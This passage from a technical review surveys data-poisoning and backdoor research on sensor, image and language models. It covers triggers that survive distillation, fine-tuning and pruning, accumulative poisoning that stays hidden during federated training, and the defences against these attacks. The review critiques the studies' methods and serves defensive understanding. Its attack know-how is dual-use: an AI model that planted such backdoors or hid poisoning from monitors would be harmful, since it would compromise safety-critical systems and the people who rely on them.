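Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, studied the idea for lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and records its surroundings as a cloud of points. In their scenario, an attacker attaches an unusual object to some cars, and data-collection vehicles record them while driving past. Human annotators correctly label these cars as cars. A detector trained on the recordings learns to associate the object with cars. Later, when a pedestrian or cyclist carries the same object, the detector classifies that person as a car. Because every label is correct, a review of the labels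 would not reveal the attack.

Parsons and Li designed the object on a computer. They trained their own detector as a stand-in for the victim's and adjusted the object's points until the stand-in reported a car wherever the object appeared. They then added the object to cars in 16 of the 3,260 training frames (0.5%) of KITTI, a public driving dataset. After further training on this data, PointPillars, a widely used detector, reported a car in place of 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists that carried the object, an average of 73%. In another 26% of cases, it missed the person without reporting a car.

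For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a ball of random points of the same size. The detector then reported a car in 42% of cases and missed the person in the other 58%. The careful design therefore made a false car much more likely, but it did not make the detector fail to detect people more often, because that happened almost every time with either object.

The comparison does not include an unpoisoned detector shown the same object. A dense cluster of extra points on top of a pedestrian might confuse any detector, and Parsons and Li optimised their object to look like a car to a detector trained on clean data. Some of the 73% may therefore be evasion, which would work without any poisoning. The success rate did rise with the share of poisoned frames, up to 83%, so poisoning the training data seems to have contributed, but it is unclear how much.

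The figures for clean accuracy have a similar gap. On untouched scenes, the poisoned detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, was 57.5, 6.1 points lower than before the additional training. Parsons and Li attribute the loss to the training itself, because the detector poisoned with random points lost 7.7 points. But both detectors were poisoned, and the paper gives no result for one that went through the same additional training on clean data.

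The result also carried over only partly to SECOND, a detector that processes the points differently. Even with 10% of the frames poisoned and a looser definition of success, the designed object produced a false car in 47.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the random ball. The designed object did better than the ball only when the researchers counted just the higher-confidence detections (25.5% against 8%).

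### From inserted points to a real object

Parsons and Li inserted the object's points into existing recordings rather than placing a real object in the street, and they describe a physical test as future work. Their experiment therefore gives the attacker control of the dataset. This matches the paper's threat model, which allows the attacker to insert poisoned samples into the training set, but not its conclusion, which describes an attacker who can only place an object in public. The poisoned frames were also among those the researchers had used to design the object, whereas someone who leaves an object on a street can't know in advance which frames the collecting company will record and keep.

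Inserted points can be physically unrealistic. A laser pulse normally returns from the first solid surface it meets, so a real object hides part of whatever is behind it, but Parsons and Li added points without removing any. They also inserted the same number of points at every distance, whereas a real object returns fewer the farther away it is. Both differences probably favour the attacker, at least for distant pedestrians and cyclists, who return so few points that the inserted ones easily outnumber them.

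Parsons and Li argue from the properties of available materials that someone could build such an object by mounting small reflectors on a frame too thin and dark for the lidar to register. They also note that it would move with a pedestrian who wore it or a cyclist who mounted it on a rack, as it did in the simulation. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the object could be made, but they don't show whether a detector would learn from it.

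An attacker might need many encounters, with different cars and in different places, to match what the researchers did with sixteen frames they chose themselves. A lidar that scans ten times a second would record sixteen frames in under two seconds, but frames from a single encounter would be nearly identical, and companies often thin out such sequences before training.

Other recent work has used real objects to activate a backdoor rather than to plant one. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a traffic cone, placed at various positions in four real-world driving scenarios, reliably triggered a poisoned lane detector. Its tests also include 50 real-world samples of a trigger that looks like mud.

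These tests show whether a trigger still works when a real sensor records it from changing angles and in changing light, which *MIRAGE* leaves open. The detector in these tests already contains the backdoor. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) only describes how an attacker might place triggers for a backdoored camera system, for instance on the back of a parked vehicle or on the road surface.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many physical attacks on vehicle cameras. Most are evasion attacks, which leave the model unchanged. In one, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a model read it as 80. Even if images from this attack later became training data, an annotator who recognised the sign would still label it as 30.

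The fan experiment by Ino and colleagues therefore remains the clearest case in which physical tampering changed a sensor's measurements, a model learned from them, and a real fault then went unnoticed. To run a comparable test for lidar, researchers would have to build the object, record it from a moving vehicle, train one detector on those recordings and another on clean ones, and show the object to both.

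## Persistence: which corruption survives training and model transfer

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error over the training examples. A rare kind of example contributes little to that average, so a model can get nearly all such examples wrong and still have a low average error. Overall accuracy on test data is also an average, so it can stay high despite these failures.

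Suppose the factory replaces the pump's detector with a classifier that names the type of damage, and 3% of its recordings come from bearings with a cracked outer ring. Before training, somebody relabels many of these recordings as healthy. Invented results on 1,000 correctly labelled test windows might look like this:

| Test windows | Number | Clean model gets right | Poisoned model gets right |
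|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked ring | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Everything else | 970 | 940 | 940 |
| All | 1,000 | 967 (96.7%) | 943 (94.3%) |

The error rate on cracked rings rises from 10% to 90%, but overall accuracy falls by only 2.4 points because cracked rings make up 3% of the test data. The fall in overall accuracy is the class's share of the test data multiplied by the drop in accuracy on that class, here 0.03 × 80 = 2.4. For a class that makes up 0.5% of the data, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 windows.

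The contractor's trick of having a worn bearing recorded as healthy produces wrong labels of the same kind.

### Trucks that a model learned to call cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested the effect on street sounds. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles from microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time, and trained a small neural network to identify which of six vehicle types made the sound. The attack relabelled some truck recordings as cars and left the sound unchanged. Dahme ran the attack three times at each poisoning rate.

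| Labels changed | Share of all recordings | Trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The rate of 0.5% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the 48 changed labels made up 26% of the about 182 truck recordings in the training set. The figures for the highest rate are inconsistent, since they imply 192 relabeled truck recordings, more than the training set held.

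The accuracy figures are also puzzling because overall accuracy didn't fall at the lowest rate. If the clean model recognised trucks and the poisoned one called 95.7% of them cars, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points. The clean model may already have confused trucks with another vehicle, such as buses, or small gains on other classes may have offset the loss. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so a model that scores 87.6% could still make many errors on the rare classes.

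In a second experiment, Dahme tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small white square to the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the square, so it had learned to misclassify trucks in general instead of learning the backdoor. Dahme attributes this to having too few clean truck recordings left for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. A backdoor needs enough correctly labelled examples for the model to also learn to classify normal inputs correctly.

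The 94.87% figure equals 37 out of 39, which suggests that the test set contained only 39 trucks. The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels can ruin accuracy on a rare class while average accuracy barely moves. But it used one small network and three runs per rate, so it is weak evidence about how few labels an attacker needs. The attacker could also edit the labels directly, which requires access to the dataset rather than control of a sensor.

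### How a trigger rule forms beside the ordinary one

A successful backdoor affects average accuracy even less, because the model goes wrong only on inputs that clean test data doesn't contain. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out why in a model small enough to solve exactly. Their data consists of two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a fixed amount in a fixed direction (the trigger), and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single artificial neuron:

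f(x) = w·x + (k/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) gives the class. The term w·x is the ordinary rule that separates the two clouds, and c is a constant. The squared term measures how far x lies along a direction u, and k sets its weight.

On clean data, the best value of k is zero. When u points along the trigger, poisoning makes k slightly negative, by an amount proportional to πA², where A is the size of the shift relative to the natural spread of the data. For an ordinary input, u·x is typically around 1, so the squared term has little effect. For an input with the trigger, u·x is around A, so if A is 5, the square is about 25 instead of 1, and the term is large enough to change the answer.

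If a clean model separates two classes with 93% accuracy and an attacker poisons 1% of one class with A set to 5, the approximate formulas of Seddik and Seddik give an attack success rate of about 77%. A linear model without the squared term reaches about 14%, and an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer on 7% of such inputs.

Clean accuracy stays almost the same because the small change in the weights moves the decision boundary away from one clean class and towards the other by the same amount. The gain on one class cancels the loss on the other, leaving only a net loss proportional to π², which is 0.0001 when π is 1%.

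The squared term also makes small amounts of poison more effective. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success, whereas the neuron needs one about 3.2 times as strong. The derivation assumes that u already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik had the neuron learn this direction, the overlap was 60% to 95% of the maximum. For image data, they tested the neuron on artificial points with the same centres and spread as the image classes, but full neural networks showed the same advantage.

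### Why clean distillation often removes a backdoor

In distillation, the student starts with fresh weights and learns from the teacher's answers on a set of inputs, so a backdoor can pass only through those answers. If a poisoned teacher and a clean one gave identical answers on every recording in the distillation set, two students, one trained from each teacher, would end up identical as long as they started from the same weights and saw the recordings in the same order. The backdoor can therefore pass only if the two teachers' answers differ on at least some of the distillation data.

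An artificial trigger doesn't occur in clean data, so a student trained on that data never sees how the teacher responds to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They poisoned a teacher with BadNets, the standard attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, and distilled it into a smaller network on clean photographs. The attack success rate fell from 99.11% in the teacher to 0.11% in the student, about what random guessing would give. The success rates of three other attacks, which used a blended-in picture, fake reflections and slight warping, fell from at least 97% to at most 0.8%.

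### Triggers that already occur in clean data

Lee and colleagues then built a backdoor that clean data does reveal, called Discover-and-Relabel (DAR). The attacker searches the training images for a pattern that many of them already share and uses it as the trigger. In one version, the attacker compares the same small patch in the bottom-right corner of every image, finds the most tightly clustered 5%, and relabels those images as the target class without changing any pixels. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by pasting that common corner onto any image. A second version does the same with the coarse, low-frequency part of the image and relabels 3%.

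A few percent of clean photographs already contain the pattern, so the teacher gives the attacker's answer on them during distillation, and the student learns to do the same. Across two teacher-student pairs, attack success rates on the students were between 94.83% and 98.96%. The backdoor also passed to students with a different architecture, with success rates between 84.64% and 96.19%. The attack lowered the larger teacher's clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

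The result depended on the distillation data. The success rate stayed at 94.76% or higher when the student learned from an unrelated photo collection or from computer-generated images. When it learned from only 50 ImageNet classes, the rate was at least 94.68% if the target class was among them and 0% if it wasn't. Lee and colleagues attribute the 0% to the loss of the images from which the student could have learned the rule. But the corner pattern presumably still occurred in photographs of the other classes. If the student had outputs only for the 50 classes it was trained on, it couldn't predict a target outside them, and the rate would be 0% regardless of what it had learned.

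This exception would seldom protect the pump. An attacker who wants to silence a fault monitor targets the "healthy" class, and hardly anyone would leave healthy recordings out of the distillation data. It matters more whether the trigger occurs in those data. The contractor's 180 Hz hum comes from a motor that only the contractor switches on, so recordings made without the motor can't pass the rule to a student. If the contractor instead chose a hum that the factory's ventilation makes on some days, ordinary recordings of worn bearings would sometimes contain it. The poisoned teacher would label these bearings healthy, and the student would learn to do the same.

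Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the teacher's training. The poisoning changes only labels, so someone who controls just the dataset might manage it too, but someone with access to one sensor couldn't search and relabel the whole dataset. The study covers only images, and the researchers added the triggers digitally. They don't report a success rate for an unpoisoned model on the same altered images.

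### When ordinary answers carry the backdoor

Leaving out the comparison with clean models can be misleading. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) reimplemented ADBA, an earlier attack on distillation, and tested its trigger on unpoisoned models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger alone made the clean teacher choose the target class 94.41% of the time, and clean students did so at similar rates. The attack seemed to survive distillation mainly because its trigger fools almost any model, which makes it an evasion attack.

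Wang and Zhao therefore designed a trigger too weak to fool a clean model, which chose the target class only 4.89% of the time. They trained a clean teacher, then fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the images carried the trigger and the target label. The victim distilled the teacher on separate, clean images. Whether the backdoor passed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

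| Learning rate for fine-tuning | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student | Clean accuracy, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 3.64% | 91.17% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 33.52% | 89.52% |
| 0.0001 | 99.87% | 97.43% | 87.17% |

All three teachers look equally compromised, but their students differ widely. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast fine-tuning creates a separate rule for the trigger without changing the teacher's other answers. They suggest that slow fine-tuning blends the rule into the features the teacher uses for clean images, which slightly changes its answers on those images too. The teacher's falling accuracy on clean images is consistent with this.

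A student can pick up such shifts because it usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for every class, not just from the top answer. Engineers soften these probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 10, 4 and 3, and the backdoor raises the second from 4 to 5. At a temperature of 1, the second class's probability goes from 0.25% to 0.67%. At a temperature of 5, it goes from 19.5% to 22.8%, so the student has a much larger change to learn from.

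The experiments fit this account. The attack's success rate on the student was 21.09% at a temperature of 1 and 97.43% at 5. Success also rose with the weight that the student gives to the teacher's probabilities relative to the true labels, from 18.51% at a weight of 0.1 to 99.49% at 0.9. Lee and colleagues found the same tendency with their corner pattern, whose success rate fell from 94.83% to 52.51% when they lowered the weight from 0.7 to 0.5.

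Even a simple trigger can survive distillation. Using a plain white square and slow fine-tuning, Wang and Zhao got attack success rates between 75% and 91% in the students, depending on the distillation method. A similar patch had almost no effect on the students of Lee and colleagues, so a trigger's shape is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer. The two studies used different datasets and poisoning rates, but the learning-rate results come from a single setup and suggest that transfer depends on how the teacher learned the trigger.

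As with DAR, the attacker controls the teacher's training, here including the learning rate and which layer to freeze. A sensor attacker has no such control. However, engineers often fine-tune ready-made models slowly to preserve what the models have learned, so a factory that did this with tampered recordings might create similar conditions by accident. This would probably require a lot of tampered data, since the lowest share Wang and Zhao tested was 10%.

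### Mixed evidence from language models

Language models are mostly too large for the devices discussed here, but they provide a harder test of whether a student must see the trigger to inherit a backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) suggests that it must, reporting attack success rates of about 20% in teachers with ordinary backdoors and below 6% in students distilled on clean text.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. The researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model built on the same base model was trained only on these sequences, using the teacher's probabilities. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and never on prompts with male names. When the student learned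 only from the numbers the teacher had chosen, without the probabilities, it needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), number sequences did not pass on a different backdoor, one that made the model refuse requests. The proposed explanation is that a rule tied to a rare trigger doesn't change the teacher's answers when the trigger is absent. That may be true of some backdoors and not others, much as in the learning-rate experiment. A shared starting point may also matter less than it seems, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that simple preferences can pass between models with different starting weights and architectures.

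### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights, so training on clean data has to remove the backdoor gradually. In the neuron of Seddik and Seddik, clean data pushes k back toward zero only weakly, because the squared term causes little error on clean inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it runs long enough, since it then amounts to retraining the model.

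The most relevant measurements for sensor data come from *BadTime* (2025), which attacks models that forecast time series. A removal rate of 0% below means the backdoor is intact, and 100% means the model follows the attacker's pattern no more closely than a clean model does. ETTh1 and ETTm1 are datasets of readings from electricity transformers. Fine-pruning is pruning followed by fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, 5% of training data | Fine-tuning, 50% | Fine-pruning, 5% | Fine-pruning, 50% |
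|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 52.0% | 88.8% | 67.9% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 18.0% | 85.7% | 53.5% | 98.2% |
| Weather | 19.5% | 94.5% | 20.5% | 62.0% |

Much of the backdoor survives further training on a small amount of clean data. Using half the training data removes most of it, but a factory with that much trustworthy data could nearly train its own model. Forecasts on clean data stayed about as accurate as a clean model's throughout, so their accuracy could not be used to tell whether the backdoor was still there.

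Results for images vary even more. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), plain fine-tuning with 5% clean data left a median attack success rate of 94.5% in object detectors. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their larger poisoned network with 1% of the clean data. The patch backdoor's success rate fell to 0.7%, but clean accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 52.5%. The blended-picture backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.9%.

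Some of this variation comes from how researchers plant the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) applied the fine-tuning settings of BackdoorBench, a standard test suite, to two sets of poisoned models. After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 1.5% on the suite's own models and 36.9% on those the researchers poisoned themselves. A defence that works on one set of poisoned models may therefore do much worse on another.

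Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the defence's settings. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. In *TARE*'s tests, NAD removed the backdoor from none of 14 models when the copy still had the backdoor, and from 13 of 14 when the copy was fine-tuned at a learning rate that removed it. Wang and Zhao found that NAD also reduced their own attack's success rate, from 99.97% to 5.76% on the teacher and to 3.34% on its student, but lowered the teacher's accuracy on clean data by 17 points. They conclude that backdoors which pass through distillation are "fundamentally delicate".

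### Pruning

Pruning as a defence relies on a backdoor using parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle. The defender runs clean data through the model and deletes the least active channels (groups of internal values that each respond to one learned feature).

Lee and colleagues tested how far this holds. For each attack, they took the eight channels that contributed most to the target class on attacked images and ranked them by how much they contributed on clean ones. The patch backdoor's channels contributed fairly little on clean images, ranking around the 16th percentile. DAR's channels ranked above the 50th, among those the teacher needs for clean images. Pruning followed by fine-tuning removed the patch backdoor completely but left the low-frequency version of DAR at 100% in the same network. The blended-picture backdoor doesn't fit the pattern, because its channels ranked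 almost as low as the patch's, around the 22nd percentile, but it survived at 99.5%.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives a similar reason why pruning failed to remove its backdoor. The poisoned samples kept their correct labels, so the network learned the trigger with the same neurons that it uses for clean samples. The researchers stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points, because pruning enough of any network destroys the backdoor along with the network's accuracy. This happened in the object detectors mentioned above, where pruning lowered the attack success rate only when detection itself collapsed.

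A backdoor's low success rate after pruning can also be temporary. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) found that fine-tuning a pruned model to restore its accuracy often revived the backdoor, in one case to a 100% success rate. Quantization alone usually does little to an ordinary backdoor. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), the backdoor's success rate stayed close to 100% at every precision tested.

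### When to expect persistence

Corruption is likely to survive training if few correct examples contradict it. This applies to a trigger that doesn't appear in clean data, and to a rare class in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. A few mislabelled windows of a common fault should have much less effect, because the model also learns from many correct ones.

Whether a backdoor survives a change of model depends on how the model is changed. Distillation on clean data should remove a backdoor that the teacher learned as a separate rule for an artificial trigger. It probably won't if the trigger occurs naturally in the distillation data, or if the backdoor has shifted the teacher's ordinary answers and the student learns mainly from softened probabilities. Brief fine-tuning on little data often leaves a backdoor in place, as does pruning that stops before accuracy drops. Training a new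 model from scratch on clean data carries nothing over from the old one.

All of these expectations depend on the later data being clean, which is doubtful when the tampering happened at a sensor. A factory that distils or fine-tunes its pump monitor will probably use its own archive, which still contains the contractor's recordings of the worn bearing with the 180 Hz hum. Distillation would then train the student on the trigger together with the poisoned teacher's answer. Even a model trained from scratch on that archive could learn the same fault.

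## Amplification while the system learns

Ino and colleagues used sound to poison the vibration detector, which learned a false normal state in a single training phase. Their experiment did not include any later training. Many systems keep learning, and each update can increase the harm from earlier tampering, leave it unchanged or undo it.

A worked example with the pump shows how both can happen. Suppose the monitor keeps a running average of the vibration, starting at 2.0, and raises an alarm for any window more than 0.6 above it. After each window that raises no alarm, the average moves a tenth of the way towards that window. The contractor rattles the housing until the average is 2.15, and shortly afterwards a bearing cracks and the vibration rises to 2.7. An untampered monitor would raise an alarm, because its alarm level is 2.6, and would leave its average unchanged. The poisoned monitor's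 alarm level is 2.75, so it raises no alarm, and its average climbs towards 2.7 and its alarm level towards 3.3. The contractor raised the alarm level by 0.15, and the monitor's updates increase the error to 0.7, an amplification factor of about 4.7. If the bearing had cracked a few hundred windows later, healthy vibration would have pulled the average back to 2.0 and the tampering would have had no effect.

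### Storing harm for a later update

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits repeated updates. It spreads poison over many updates that barely change the model's accuracy, and a later update ruins the model.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on some data, and its gradient ∇L points in the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Each update moves the weights θ a small step the opposite way:

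θ_new = θ − β ∇L(batch; θ)

Here β is the learning rate. The update lowers the loss on the current batch, but the operator cares about the loss on separate validation data. For a small step, that loss changes approximately as follows:

L(validation; θ_new) ≈ L(validation; θ) − β ∇L(validation; θ) · ∇L(batch; θ)

The dot between the two gradients means their lengths multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them. Normally the gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the product is positive and learning from the batch also helps on the validation data. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the update makes the model worse on that data.

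With a learning rate of 0.1 and two gradients of length 2 that are 60 degrees apart, the dot product is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the validation loss falls by 0.2. With different weights, both gradients might have length 5 and be 120 degrees apart. The dot product is then 5 × 5 × (−0.5) = −12.5, and the loss rises by 1.25. The same batch can produce both results, because the gradients depend on the weights as well as the data.

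An ordinary poisoner changes only the batch. Pang and colleagues also use the preceding batches to steer the weights to a place where the last batch does more damage. They alter each of these earlier batches so that its gradient points as closely as possible along

∇L(clean batch; θ) + λ ∇[∇L(validation; θ) · ∇L(last batch; θ)]

Following the clean batch's gradient keeps the model learning normally, which preserves its accuracy. Each update also follows the gradient of the product, which lowers the product and makes the last batch a little more harmful. The number λ sets the balance between the two gradients. An operator who tests accuracy during this phase sees roughly the current validation loss, which the attack holds steady, but not how the next batch will change that loss.

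### How much the hidden phase adds

For their main test, Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data, or 20,000 updates on 100 images each, and reached an accuracy of 83.38%. A single poisoned batch then lowered it to 72.07%. In another run, the model's accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 hidden updates, but one more update, on an unaltered batch, lowered it to 27.66%.

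Measured against the clean model, the harm rose from about 1.3 points before the last update to about 56 after it, which would be an amplification factor of more than 40. The exact figure means little because the initial harm is so small and the clean model did not go through 1,000 extra updates of its own.

The runs also used different amounts of poison. The attackers altered all 1,000 batches in the hidden phase, compared with one batch in the other run. Pang and colleagues put this at 4.76% of all the data the model received, since the hidden phase took 2 of the 42 passes. Part of the final drop is therefore harm that built up over 1,000 updates and took effect all at once. Their shorter runs support this, as accuracy after a clean last batch was 84.12% with 50 hidden updates, 63.02% with 200 and 41.71% with 500.

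Storing harm is useful to an attacker only if the system limits how much one update can do. Without a limit, a single poisoned update scaled up by a factor of 50 reduced accuracy to 10.18%, about the level of guessing. The main test used gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a fixed size. With clipping, accuracy after a single poisoned update stayed above 70% at every scale tested, but the attacker got around the limit in the hidden phase by using many updates of permitted size. A limit one hundred times as strict kept accuracy between 76.55% and 82.72% even after the hidden phase, but strict clipping also slows ordinary learning.

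### Altering updates and altering images

The main test simulates federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting weight changes to a server, which adds them up. The attacker in this test alters those changes directly, as someone who had taken over a participating device could. Tampering with a device's sensor doesn't give an attacker that ability.

Pang and colleagues ran separate tests in which the attacker could make only slight changes to the images. The drops were much smaller:

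| What the attacker altered | Hidden phase | Last batch | Accuracy before last update | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | None | Poisoned | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Weight changes | 1,000 updates | Clean | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| Images | None | Poisoned | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Images | Yes | Poisoned | 81.16% | 70.13% |
| Images | Yes | Clean | 80.90% | 76.94% |

The hidden phase still increased the drop caused by a poisoned batch from 2.9 points to 11. When the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, the drop was 6.2 points. Some of the larger drops in these tests also depended on raising the optimiser's momentum, a training setting that makes each update continue in the direction of earlier ones. An attacker who controls only the data couldn't change this setting.

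Even with images alone, the attacker needs the model's weights at every step, some validation data, and the last batch before it arrives. Federated learning supplies the weights, because the server sends the current model to every participant. It also makes tampering harder to spot, since a person can't judge a long list of weight changes by eye as they could a suspicious picture. An attacker who controls only some of the devices can compensate for the honest ones. If the attack needs a total change of −3 in some weight and the honest devices contribute +2, the attacker's devices send −5. This requires knowing or predicting what the honest devices will send, and clipping may prevent such a large change.

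An accumulative attack, like a backdoor, lies dormant until it is triggered, but the trigger comes during training rather than from an attacker who presents it during use. The contractor therefore wouldn't have to return to the pump at the right moment, but would have to know the monitor's weights and its future training data, and has neither.

### Sequences of updates without access to the model

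A much weaker attacker can still do damage when a model learns one task after another. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker applies a standard image corruption such as blur and leaves the labels correct. In one version, the attacker corrupts only half of the classes in the task, so the network can tell those classes from the rest by the corruption instead of by what the images show.

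One experiment split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned one task. When the network learned all ten classes together, the poisoning did not affect accuracy on the clean classes. When it learned the tasks in sequence, accuracy fell on clean classes learned both before and after the poisoned task. In sequential training, each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. The network also kept no old examples that could have corrected it, as is likely on a device with little memory.

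This attacker is the closest to someone tampering with a sensor, because a smeared lens also blurs every picture and leaves the labels correct. However, Pawlak and colleagues applied the corruption digitally. They also compared sequential training with joint training instead of measuring the harm before and after a particular update, so their result shows that harm spreads across tasks but doesn't give an amplification factor.

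Further updates can also dilute poison. Suppose the monitor estimates normal vibration as the plain average of weekly measurements, and the attacker raises the measurement by 1.0 in each poisoned week. Three poisoned weeks leave the average 0.058 too high after one year and 0.006 too high after ten. An attacker who poisons every tenth week keeps the average 0.1 too high for as long as the attack continues.

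Hu and Duan (2026) proved a general version of this in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for methods that penalise each update for moving the weights too far from their previous values. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks and pushes the data in a consistent direction, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model eventually becomes accurate. The system can't distinguish such a push from a real change in conditions, so a penalty strong enough to resist the attack also stops the model from learning what it should. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, K, the error shrinks in proportion to K²/T as the total number of tasks, T, grows, as long as the system checks its updates for poison. This guarantee applies to linear models and an attacker who changes only the labels.

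### Detecting poison by how the model changes

Inspecting the images in an accumulative attack is of limited use because they differ so little from clean ones. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), Zhu, Guo and colleagues instead compare the current model's answer on each incoming image with that of an earlier saved copy. An attacker designs the poisoned images to affect the current model, and the earlier copy's answers to them tend to be different. On CIFAR-10, with a copy saved 28 passes earlier, the average difference between the two answers was 0.73 for clean images and 4.02 for poisoned ones.

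The scores depend on the age of the saved copy. With a copy saved only 4 passes earlier, the averages were 0.43 and 0.73. On another network design, VGG-11, poisoned images often scored slightly lower than clean ones until the copy was 28 passes old, so a defender using a more recent copy would often have been wrong to expect higher scores from poisoned images.

When the difference for an image exceeds a threshold, Zhu and colleagues don't discard the image but alter it slightly in the direction that lowers the model's loss, which tends to reverse what the attacker did. They compared this with gradient clipping and with correcting every image regardless of its score, starting from a model with 86.3% accuracy:

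| Defence | Accuracy after hidden phase | Accuracy after last batch | Accuracy after clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting flagged images | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

Correcting only the flagged images gave the best result under attack and did not reduce performance on clean data, whereas correcting every image reduced it by about 7 points. Simple clipping came within 2.2 points of the best result, so most of the protection is available without detection.

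The attack in this test was also short. Zhu and colleagues released the last batch as soon as the training loss passed a monitoring threshold, which took one batch without a defence and three batches with a defence. The undefended model's accuracy had already dropped by more than 10 points by then, so the attack was noticeable during the phase meant to be hidden. The test provides little evidence about an attacker who spends 1,000 updates staying within normal limits.

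An attacker who knows about the detector can design images that the current and earlier models treat alike, but this weakens the attack. On an undefended model, the drop from the last batch shrank from 30 points to 21 under a mild version of this constraint and to 5.4 under a strong one. The test doesn't show how strong the constraint must be to get past the detector.

The defence by Hu and Duan examines the updates themselves. A large change in the weights can come from poisoned data or from clean data correcting earlier poison, so their method compares two successive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. It discards both updates if the result is far above its recent average. In experiments with 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned at random, the method detected every attack. In one of these experiments, on a pretrained network that updated only its last layer,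 test accuracy looked stable throughout the attack.

Both defences use memory to store information about the model's past. Zhu and colleagues store a second copy of the model. For a model with p weights, Hu and Duan store 3p² + 2p extra numbers, or about 192 million for the 8,000 weights the fan detector updates. An approximation can reduce this to a small multiple of p. A server could run either method, but a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory could at best run a reduced version.

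### A world model between the data and the robot

So far, the poisoned data has gone directly into the model that later makes the errors, but developers increasingly put a world model in between. A world model predicts what will happen next, for instance how a scene will look after a robot moves its arm. Real robot demonstrations are expensive to record, so developers use world models to generate more of them or to simulate the environment in which a robot's control program trains.

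*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sells recordings of remote-controlled robots. The recordings show safe behaviour, and the attacker changes only the colours of the video frames, within a small range. The paper requires that a robot trained directly on these recordings still behave safely. The harm arises when a developer feeds the frames to a world model and trains a robot on its output. If the recordings are harmless by themselves, the harm before this stage is zero, so the amplification factor is undefined.

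Their complete demonstration uses reinforcement learning, in which a control program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program had to steer an agent to a goal in a simple simulated space with a wall. It trained inside DINO-WM, a world model that the attacker didn't modify. The attacker altered 5% of the starting images, which also contained a trigger. From an altered image, DINO-WM made sensible predictions if the program moved the agent down and to the right. After other actions, its predictions became nonsense and the program couldn't reach its goal. The program therefore learned to choose that move whenever the trigger appeared.

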